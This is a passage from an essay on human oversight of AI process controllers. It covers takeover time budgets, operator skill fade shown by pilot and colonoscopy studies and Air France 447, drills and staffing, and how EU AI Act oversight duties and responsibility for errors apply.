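In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying over the Pacific at 41,000 feet when an engine on the right wing lost power. The autopilot kept the wings level by steering against the uneven thrust while the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, its correction disappeared, and the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. US accident investigators listed the captain's over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, but the level wings had also hidden how much the autopilot was correcting.

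The following time budget for a similar upset on the tower uses invented figures. At 14:00 one of the two valves begins to stick. The controller compensates by steadily opening the other from 40% to its limit of 60%, which it reaches at 14:30. The liquid level stays at 50% until then, after which it rises by one point a minute, setting off an alarm at 60% (14:40) and tripping the interlock at 70% (14:50).

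An operator who takes over needs time to:

- notice the request and leave another task: 1 minute
- read the state of the tower: 4 minutes
- find the fault, with a call to someone outside: 5 minutes
- choose and enter new settings: 2 minutes
- wait for the level to stop rising: 10 minutes

This adds up to 22 minutes.

| When the system asks for help | Time | Minutes until the interlock trips | Minutes to spare |
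|---|---|---|---|
| The second valve has used half its room | 14:15 | 35 | 13 |
| The second valve reaches its limit | 14:30 | 20 | −2 |
| The level alarm sounds | 14:40 | 10 | −12 |

In the last two rows, an operator who does everything right still loses the production run. After the earliest request, an operator who needs 15 minutes to find the fault instead of 5 would still have 3 minutes to spare. A plant should therefore fill in the budget with times from its slower simulator runs, because a large share of takeovers would overrun a budget based on averages. The figures also assume that the operator can still set the valves well by hand, which takes practice.

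If the second valve uses half its room on every stormy day, asking for help earlier will give operators many unnecessary requests. One solution is to display the remaining room continuously, without an alarm, and to ask for help only when the valve is on course to reach its limit within, say, 15 minutes. In the example, this would also produce a request at 14:15, but a valve that had opened to 50% and stayed there would not trigger one.

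When the time budget cannot be met even with an early request, the system needs a way to give the operator more time. Suppose it automatically reduces the feed to the tower when the second valve reaches its limit, so that the level rises by only half a point a minute. The interlock would then trip after 40 minutes instead of 20, and the operator would have 18 minutes to spare. If no such action exists, the design should not rely on an operator takeover, and the system should hand over to a fallback controller or shut the unit down.

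### What the operator needs to see

A takeover screen should show the operator what someone already in control would know. On the tower, this means the level and its trend, both valve positions, and how far each valve has moved from its usual setting. That last reading would have revealed the sticking valve while the level was still normal. The screen should also state why the system is handing over, how long the operator has, and which parts of the process remain automatic.

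Control engineers usually start manual mode from the controller's last output, so that the valve does not jump when the operator takes over. This prevents a sudden loss of correction like the one on the 747, but it leaves the operator with an unusual setting. If the screen doesn't mark the setting as a correction for a fault, the operator may take it for normal, or move it back to its usual position and make the upset worse.

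The formaldehyde experiment exposed several smaller faults that would matter in a takeover. Amazu and colleagues found that participants without ranked alarms worked by trial and error, because they could not tell which alarm was critical. Several people did not notice an AI suggestion straight away. Some procedures did not say how long to wait after an action, which tempted participants to act again before the first action had taken effect. One person pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms.

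Each of these problems is fairly easy to fix. The takeover request can have its own sound and a fixed place on the screen, and the system can hold back minor alarms for a few minutes, as long as the operator can still call them up. The screen can also show, next to the first recommended action, when its effect should appear, for example "level should stop rising by 14:37".

Operators should also have no doubt about who is in control. The system can keep running or hold the process in a safe condition until the operator confirms the takeover, and switch to the fallback if the operator doesn't confirm. Confirming doesn't show that the operator understands the situation. Trainers can test this by pausing a simulated takeover after a minute and asking what has failed, where the level is heading and how much time is left.

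## Keeping operators able to take over

A good takeover screen can show that a valve is sticking, but the operator still has to know what to do. On the butadiene tower, a takeover depends on three abilities. *Hand skill* is moving the valves by the right amount at the right time. *Diagnosis* is working out which valve, sensor or pump has failed. The third ability is knowing what *normal* looks like. For example, an operator who knows that the second valve usually sits near 40% on a dry night can recognise 52% as unusual. Bainbridge argued that such abilities fade without use, and later research suggests that some fade more than others.

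### What airline pilots kept

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, turned off. With both off on the arrival, the group missed one of 48 assigned courses and five of 48 assigned altitudes. With the autopilot on, they missed no courses and one altitude, and the difference was not statistically significant.

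The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying. The researchers asked them to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, which all 16 had learned to do but none still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how to use the equipment, but many then lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway is not in sight. Three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot finished the exercise without a significant error.

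The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would have announced the failures. When an altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning, which activates when the wings are close to losing lift. Half the pilots set it off at least four times.

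Casner and colleagues had no earlier results for these pilots, so the errors do not prove that their skills had declined. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation). The researchers suggest that following the automation's work closely keeps the skill alive. However, people whose minds wander easily may navigate worse for that reason alone.

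The reassuring result about pilots' hand skills may not carry over to a plant. Those skills consist largely of well-practised eye and hand movements. A tower operator types in a number and waits ten minutes for its effect, so running the tower "by hand" mostly means predicting what will happen, which is closer to the skills the pilots struggled with.

### Detection rates after AI arrived

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres then used the tool only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

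Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of these examinations (145 of 648), down from 28.4% (226 of 795). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

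Something other than the AI might have caused the fall in detection. The study was observational, and the researchers could not adjust for everything that changed. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Poland had also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, said the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

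The detailed results also leave room for doubt. The largest falls were at the two centres that started with the highest rates, so they could partly be chance highs returning to average. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. An editorial on another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's findings a "reassuring signal".

Whether the doctors lost a skill or changed a habit would matter in a control room, because an old habit might return within a shift, while a lost skill needs retraining. A plant could find out which had happened to its crews by having each one run the process manually for several shifts in a row and checking whether poor performance at the start improves quickly.

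The study also shows a problem with comparing AI and manual control once the AI is in use. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so the AI appeared to help, but both rates were below the original 28.4%. If a plant alternates between AI and manual days to measure its steam savings, the manual results may also be worse than they would have been before the AI. Engineers should therefore record how well operators run the process before introducing the system, because they cannot collect that baseline later.

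There is little direct evidence from plants and control rooms. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured process operators' manual skill before and after an AI controller took over, and the companies' accounts of the Yokkaichi tower report no such test. The nearest recent evidence is Hendrikse's survey of air traffic controllers. Fading manual skills were a main finding, though the survey relied on controllers' own reports and did not measure skill. Writing on allAfrica, Hendrikse adds that training had not fully prepared controllers to operate the automated systems, and that failures increased their workload.

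### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA, the French accident investigation authority, describes the sequence in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

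The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute while losing speed. A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection but did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

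In the original fault, no airspeed display was wrong for more than about a minute, and the aircraft would have stayed practically level if nobody had pushed or pulled the stick. The crew needed to keep it near its normal angle and thrust, make small corrections to keep the wings level, and recognise that only the speed readings had failed. They had trouble with all three. Their control movements were too large, nobody diagnosed the fault or the stall, and they did not recognise how far they had departed from normal high-altitude flight.

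According to the BEA, the co-pilots had no in-flight training in manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude, when they knew the warning was coming. The accident is therefore weak evidence that long use of automation erodes skill, and clearer evidence of what can happen when pilots need a skill they had not developed in training.

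Other causes lay in the aircraft and the organisations behind it. The aircraft displayed no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The flight director disappeared and reappeared, at times indicating a climb when the crew needed to lower the nose. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. Airbus and Air France already knew about the icing, and Air France had fitted replacement probes to the first of its aircraft two days before the crash. Crews in earlier incidents had also failed to apply the airspeed procedure, but neither the companies nor the regulators had acted on the pattern.

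In May 2026, a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". Both said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

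### When operators stop producing demonstrations

If a control system learned by imitating operators, people who can do the job are needed to retrain it as well as to take over from it. Engineers can redesign an autopilot without such people because they can work from the physics of flight.

Suppose a clone ran the tower's valves in closed loop. Operators setting them by hand had produced about 35,000 demonstrations a year. The log would still gain as many settings each year, but nearly all would be the clone's. A new clone trained on that log would learn the old one's errors. It would also score very well on held-out shifts, because the old clone would have produced those too.

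This might go unnoticed until the plant changed. Suppose that in the eighth year engineers replace a heat exchanger, and the tower starts responding twice as fast. The original demonstrations now teach corrections that are too strong or mistimed, and NTT's capped correction would not make up for this. Engineers need new demonstrations, but nobody has routinely run the tower by hand for eight years.

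Staff turnover makes this worse. If the plant has 20 operators and replaces its two longest-serving ones each year, then after five years half of the operators will never have set the valves as part of their normal work, and after ten years this will be true of all of them. The research offers little reassurance about these newcomers, because Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots mastered the skills in the first place, and all the Polish doctors were experienced before the AI was introduced.

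The plant also loses the people who can judge the system. At Yokkaichi, veteran operators had to be satisfied with the controller's instructions before it ran the tower. Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations, but someone still has to judge whether the simulator behaves like the real tower and whether an unfamiliar valve move is useful or dangerous. Operators who have only watched the system may judge a new version by how closely it resembles the old one.

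Engineers can slow this loss with little effort by labelling every setting in the log with who or what chose it, keeping the original demonstrations with a description of the equipment at the time, and recording interviews with experienced operators before they retire. These records describe the plant as it was, so once it changes, only people who still practise can demonstrate how to run it.

### Scheduled manual shifts

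In a scheduled manual shift, operators run the process themselves while the AI system calculates settings without applying them or showing them to the operators. The operators get practice, and engineers get new demonstrations that they can compare with the system's settings.

If each of five crews runs the tower by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, they will operate it manually for 480 hours a year, or about 5.5% of the time, and provide 1,920 new demonstrations. If the AI system uses 40% less steam than operators do, as the companies report, this manual operation reduces the overall saving to about 38%. Product quality may also vary more during those shifts.

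Practising only on calm days would leave crews unprepared for storms. A new operator could start in steady conditions, then move on to rain and load changes with an experienced colleague alongside. The interlocks would stay active, and the crew would agree in advance when to switch back. Engineers should check these demonstrations before using them as training data, because an operator who is out of practice may provide worse examples than those in the archive.

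Operators also get some practice on ordinary shifts if they enter a setting before seeing the recommendation. This exercises their judgement, but they don't have to deal with the consequences of a series of their own decisions.

### Drills for rare failures

Crews will seldom encounter a sticking valve or a false level reading during manual shifts, so they need to train for these faults in a simulator. Real takeovers are far too rare to keep anyone in practice.

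Suppose the tower needs a difficult takeover once every two years and five crews share the shifts equally. Each crew then faces one every ten years on average. If takeovers occur at random, a crew has an e⁻¹, or about 37%, chance of facing none in ten years. An operator could spend a decade on the tower and become one of its most senior staff without ever handling a difficult takeover in real operation.

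How often to drill depends on how quickly the skill fades. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' control skills held up well, but their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. No equivalent figure exists for tower operators, so a drill every three months would be a reasonable starting point, and the plant could adjust the interval based on the results.

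| | Five crews together | Each crew |
|---|---|---|
| Real takeovers | 1 in two years | 1 in ten years |
| Drill sessions, one per crew every three months | 40 in two years | 40 in ten years |
| Faults practised, two per session | 80 in two years | 80 in ten years |

If the plant has identified eight kinds of fault that need a takeover, each crew practises every kind once a year. With four-hour sessions and three operators per crew, this takes 240 operator-hours a year, plus trainers' time and the cost of keeping the simulator up to date.

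Frequent drills can still fail if crews know what is coming. The BEA found that Air France's simulator exercises followed known scenarios and so did not prepare crews for surprise. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who reported practising odd instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar faults. Trainers should vary the fault, its symptoms and the moment it starts, and include sessions in which nothing fails. They should also start some drills with the AI system in control and already compensating for a hidden fault, because a real takeover may begin that way.

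### Staffing for the failure

Even a well-practised operator can have too much to do when automation fails. Suppose one operator supervises six AI-controlled units, and running each by hand takes four minutes of work in every 15. If a network fault stops all six controllers, the operator has 24 minutes of work to do every 15 minutes. Running the units then takes at least two people, although one was enough while the controllers were working.

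Calling someone in from home may not solve this, because if the colleague takes 45 minutes to arrive and the tower's interlock trips after 35, the production run is lost. A plant could keep a second qualified operator on site, doing work they can drop at once, such as planning maintenance. With five crews, that means five extra posts, which may cancel much of the labour saving that justified the AI system. Alternatively, the operator could shut down three units and run the other three. Running three units takes 12 minutes in every 15, which leaves little time for diagnosis or phone calls, so the plant should try this in a drill before relying on it.

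### A timed test without the system

A plant has to switch the AI system off and run without it for a set time to find out whether the fallback works, because drills and staffing plans show only that the plant has prepared.

The test should also remove other AI tools that operators would lose in the same failure, such as forecasts or alarm ranking, but leave conventional alarms and interlocks on. Before starting, managers should set the pass mark and the conditions for stopping early. For example, a crew might pass by bringing the process within its normal limits in 30 minutes and keeping it there until the end of the shift. Comparing the results with the baseline from before the AI was introduced then shows whether a crew's performance has declined or the weather made the day difficult.

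A short test on a weekday morning could succeed because the best operator and two engineers happened to be there. A 72-hour test would cover nine eight-hour shifts, including nights, and show whether crews can hand over to one another without the system's help. It would take less than 1% of the year, though the plant would lose the AI system's savings for those three days and might make some off-specification product. Crews that have not run the process by hand recently should start with an hour, with experienced staff present, and build up to the full 72 hours.

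If a crew fails the test, the plant can add practice, assign more people or reduce the system's authority until the crew passes a repeat test. If managers decide that even a one-hour test on a calm day is too dangerous, they should stop counting operators as the fallback and rely on a simple controller or an automatic shutdown that they have tested.

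## Meeting legal duties and assigning responsibility

Running a plant for 72 hours without its AI system provides evidence of what its operators can do, whereas legal rules tend to be based on the assumption that they are capable. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some control systems, though this duty is not yet in force as of December 2026. The Act sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch.

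### Which control systems the AI Act covers

The Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) set out two ways a system can qualify. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product-safety laws in the Act's Annex I and needs third-party assessment. It is also high-risk if Annex III lists its use, which includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

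A control system's classification therefore usually depends on whether it counts as a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined that term in July. A component qualifies if either its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or its failure would endanger them. The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation and similar aims, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

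If the butadiene tower were in the EU, its controller would probably be high-risk under the AI Act only if it were a safety component of a product covered by Annex I, such as pressure equipment. Chemical plants are not among the Annex III sectors, and the controller's purpose is to hold a level and save steam. The tower's owner would still have duties under other laws. For example, the Seveso III Directive requires companies that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents.

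It is harder to decide whether a combustion controller is a safety component. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Commission's draft counts an efficiency optimiser in a household gas appliance as one, whatever its maker calls it, because a failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. The draft is narrower for infrastructure. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the company using it must be a designated "critical entity". An optimiser at a power station could therefore fall outside the category even if its failure were more dangerous than that of a household boiler. This is hard to reconcile with the text adopted in July, under which a system is a safety component if its failure would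 be dangerous.

The electricity examples in the European Commission's draft *Critical Infrastructure* are also difficult to apply. One anomaly detector counts as high-risk because it supports decisions about load distribution and shutdowns, while another does not, because a human operator checks the anomalies it finds. Yet under the draft, human involvement does not affect classification, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports.

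A third example, a system that warns a control centre of coming outages, is out of scope partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning leaves out missed warnings, which matter because operators who have come to depend on the system may take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong.

The guidelines are not binding and do not appear to be final yet. A grid company with an advisory tool like GridOptions would be prudent to assume the tool may be high-risk.

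| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III, such as a safety component in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products still directly under the Act, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through new machinery rules, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft and air traffic management | Through aviation rules, with no single date |
| High-risk systems in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
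| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

The Annex III duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The December 2027 date was still in place in late November, when Uuk (2026) gave it in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* for a related duty to assess effects on fundamental rights.

If a grid company installs a controller in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the exemption for existing systems may mean that the high-risk duties never apply to it. It is less clear whether retraining counts as a significant change. Adjusting a clone for a new season seems minor, but giving it new inputs and authority over four more valves looks like a significant change. A company should get advice on this before it retrains.

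### What the Act asks of human oversight

The Act divides the work between the provider, generally the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
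- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and tell workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace. The union complained that it had no part in designing or testing the FAA's SMART platform, and a duty to inform workers would not have addressed that complaint.

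A company can be both provider and deployer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that a company can take on the provider's duties by substantially modifying someone else's system. A plant might also be the provider if it has a supplier build a system that imitates the plant's own operators, for use under the plant's name. The plant would then need the technical documentation, which is hard to compile afterwards if nobody recorded whose decisions went into the training data.

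Article 14's wording on automation bias is weak because it requires only that supervisors be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system. A provider might try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual and an hour of training, but warnings have often failed to prevent over-reliance. In Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 experiment, participants knew that the automation was unreliable and still missed many of its failures.

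Technical standards could make the duty more exact by specifying how to test oversight. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, are presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard had come out by the time of the update. It covers quality management, so companies have no harmonised standard for human oversight.

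### Aviation, industrial plants and nuclear power

Aviation keeps its own regulators, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. EASA first formally proposed such rules, on AI trustworthiness, in November 2025. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale. It is limited to supervised and unsupervised learning, so it would cover a behavioural clone but not a controller trained by reinforcement learning. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

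The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan rather than a set of rules. It favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low. It also distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed once in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. Testers can examine learned AI before use, but a test of learning AI may be out of date a month later. The roadmap's principles also include not personifying AI, because only the people who build and use it can be held accountable.

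Many countries do not require certification of automated air traffic control systems or AI. Hendrikse writes on allAfrica that no explicit international standard obliges national regulators to certify them. South Africa's regulator does not require certification either, and reports a shortage of skilled inspectors.

For industrial plants, the most specific official guidance comes from cybersecurity agencies. In December 2025, the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to understand the risks of AI, check that it suits the task, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. They warn that dependence on AI can erode the manual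 skills needed when it fails, and they advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance is not binding, but an investigator could well ask after an accident why a plant had ignored it.

Functional safety standards, which cover equipment such as interlocks, make little provision for learned systems. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction at all but the lowest of its four safety integrity levels. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is more flexible. It sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need extra measures, and those for which no adequate measures are yet known. It also considers how a plant uses the AI. The tower's controller is not a safety function, but it can affect safety indirectly, for instance by raising the level so often that the plant needs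 its interlock ten times a year instead of once. Technical reports don't set requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a specification that would.

In nuclear power, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals instead of prescribing technology. It neither bans AI nor gives it a special route to approval. As with any other equipment, a plant must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Bye, a researcher, takes a similar view. He notes that AI engineers may be satisfied with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. He also asks of the AI Act, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" He argues that if operators are to oversee AI, designers must plan for that role from the first day.

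### The case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for such oversight and argues that they can fail to achieve their purpose. They rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do dependably. He adds that requiring oversight can make matters worse by making a faulty system seem safe, so that officials approve something they would otherwise have refused.

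Suppose a regulator will accept at most 10 uncorrected errors a year from an automated grid controller that makes 100. The vendor says supervisors will catch 95% of them, leaving 5, and the regulator approves the system. In practice the supervisors catch 40%, leaving 60. Without the promise of supervision, the regulator would have rejected the system and the grid would have avoided these 60 errors, though it would still have had whatever errors people make without the system.

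Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that it is a mistake to assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The combination can have faults that neither has alone, such as a late handover to someone who has lost track of the process. They want the law to regulate the person and machine as one system and to state what the person is there to do.

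Green's cases come from government, where officials may never learn whether they judged someone correctly. A tower operator often sees the effect of a setting within minutes, which should make some errors easier to catch. But the argument still holds if supervisors catch fewer errors than was assumed when the system was approved. The experiments on complacency and automation bias make this likely wherever nobody has measured how many errors supervisors catch.

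### What oversight can still do

Catching errors is only one reason to have a person in charge. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles, among them keeping a system going when it fails, justifying decisions and being accountable for them. An operator who catches few wrong valve settings may still be the one who shuts the unit down when a pipe leaks, calls the fire service and later explains what happened. Removing the operator because of a poor detection rate would mean losing these other functions too.

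A plant can also test its oversight. If it claims that its supervisors catch at least 90% of the controller's serious errors, trainers can insert such errors in a simulator and count how many the supervisors catch. If the true rate is only 90%, the chance of catching *n* errors in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 29. Catching all 29 of 29 inserted errors would therefore support the claim at the usual 95% confidence. If the supervisors miss one, they would need to catch 45 of 46 to support it at the same confidence.

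Green similarly proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that their planned oversight works. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a regulator could ask for the same evidence, and a plant could offer it voluntarily. Until someone requires that evidence, though, a company can formally meet much of the duty with a manual, a training record and a stop button.

Accountability justifies human oversight only if operators can understand decisions and change them. Operators cannot explain a decision they did not understand, and holding them to account for one they could not have changed is pointless. If the only purpose of the role is to give the company someone to name as responsible after an accident, it leaves the operator worse off and the public no safer.

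### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

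One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light appeared to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed that the system held too much water and wrongly cut back the emergency supply. Much of the early blame fell on them, although the official inquiry also found serious faults in their training, the procedures and the design of the control room.

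Her other main case is Air France 447, where attention focused on the pilots. The 2026 appeal judgment shifted the blame to the airline and the manufacturer, but it came 17 years after the crash. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The Tempe crash is a less clear example than Three Mile Island, because the operator was not watching the road and deserved some of the blame. But it was unfair that Uber bore so little of the legal blame when its own decisions had contributed to the crash.

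A less visible version of the problem arises in air traffic control. Most of the controllers in Hendrikse's survey said that they used workarounds, meaning unofficial procedures that get past a system's limitations. She reports that incidents followed, such as reduced separation between aircraft, and asks who would be liable if a workaround led to an accident. The controller would formally have broken procedure, but if managers knew that the traffic could not move without the workaround and left it in place, they would in effect have approved it.

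The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly determines who pays for damage, a question the AI Act leaves open. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If an operator's mistake also contributed to a neighbour's injury, that does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the neighbour. The directive does not cover how an employer treats that operator, and it excludes damage to property used only for business, such as the tower itself.

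### When it is fair to hold a supervisor responsible

People generally accept that someone can be blamed only if they knew, or should have known, what was going wrong, and could have done something about it. For someone supervising an AI system, these two conditions amount to four requirements.

- *Information.* The screen shows the evidence that would reveal the error, such as a second level gauge, and not just the system's conclusion.
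- *Time.* The supervisor can examine that evidence before the decision takes effect, with all their other duties counted.
- *Authority.* They can reject the advice or stop the system without asking permission and without suffering for it. The operators at Yokkaichi had an off switch, but several of them phoned to ask whether they could use it.
- *Skill.* They have had enough recent practice to recognise a wrong setting and choose a better one.

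Strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. An expert with full authority and ten minutes to spare still can't detect a faulty sensor if no other reading contradicts it.

Suppose the tower's AI system is in advisory mode. At 14:15 it recommends opening a valve to 48%, and the operator presses "accept" ten seconds later. The setting is wrong, and the product goes out of specification. The log records the time and the operator's name, which makes the acceptance look like a considered decision by a qualified person.

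Whether ten seconds was enough depends on the error. If the recommendation was based on a level reading of 56% and the screen showed the second gauge's 49% beside it, the operator could have compared the two numbers in that time. If the operator also had the authority and training to act on the difference, it is fair to hold them partly responsible. If finding the error meant working out the setting independently, which might take four minutes, ten seconds was far too short.

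The investigator should then ask why the operator took only ten seconds. Suppose the operator looks after six units, each with a recommendation every 15 minutes, for a total of 24 an hour. At four minutes each, working them all out would take 96 minutes of every hour, so whoever decided on six units per person chose a system without full review. Even a one-minute check of each would take 24 minutes an hour, which is feasible in a quiet period but perhaps not during an upset on another unit.

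If the operator had only the tower to watch, the short look was more of a personal choice. It may still have been reasonable after months of good advice, especially if the plant never told operators which recommendations needed a full check. Managers may also have encouraged it. Operators will learn to accept recommendations if managers praise a high acceptance rate or ask them to explain only their rejections in writing.

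The operator's skill could also change who is at fault. A veteran might see immediately that 48% is too high for a dry afternoon, but someone who joined after the system arrived and has never set the valve by hand may not know what is normal. In that case the fault lies mainly with the company that gave them the job without that practice.

A plant can prepare for these questions before anything goes wrong. The log should record what the screen showed, how long the operator had to respond, and which other alarms were active, so that investigators have more than a name and a time. The company should decide in writing who is responsible for the sensors, the model, the staffing and the training. If the staffing allows only ten seconds for each recommendation, the plant should classify the system as closed-loop control, add the limits, monitor and interlocks this requires, and stop recording the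 system's decisions as the operator's.
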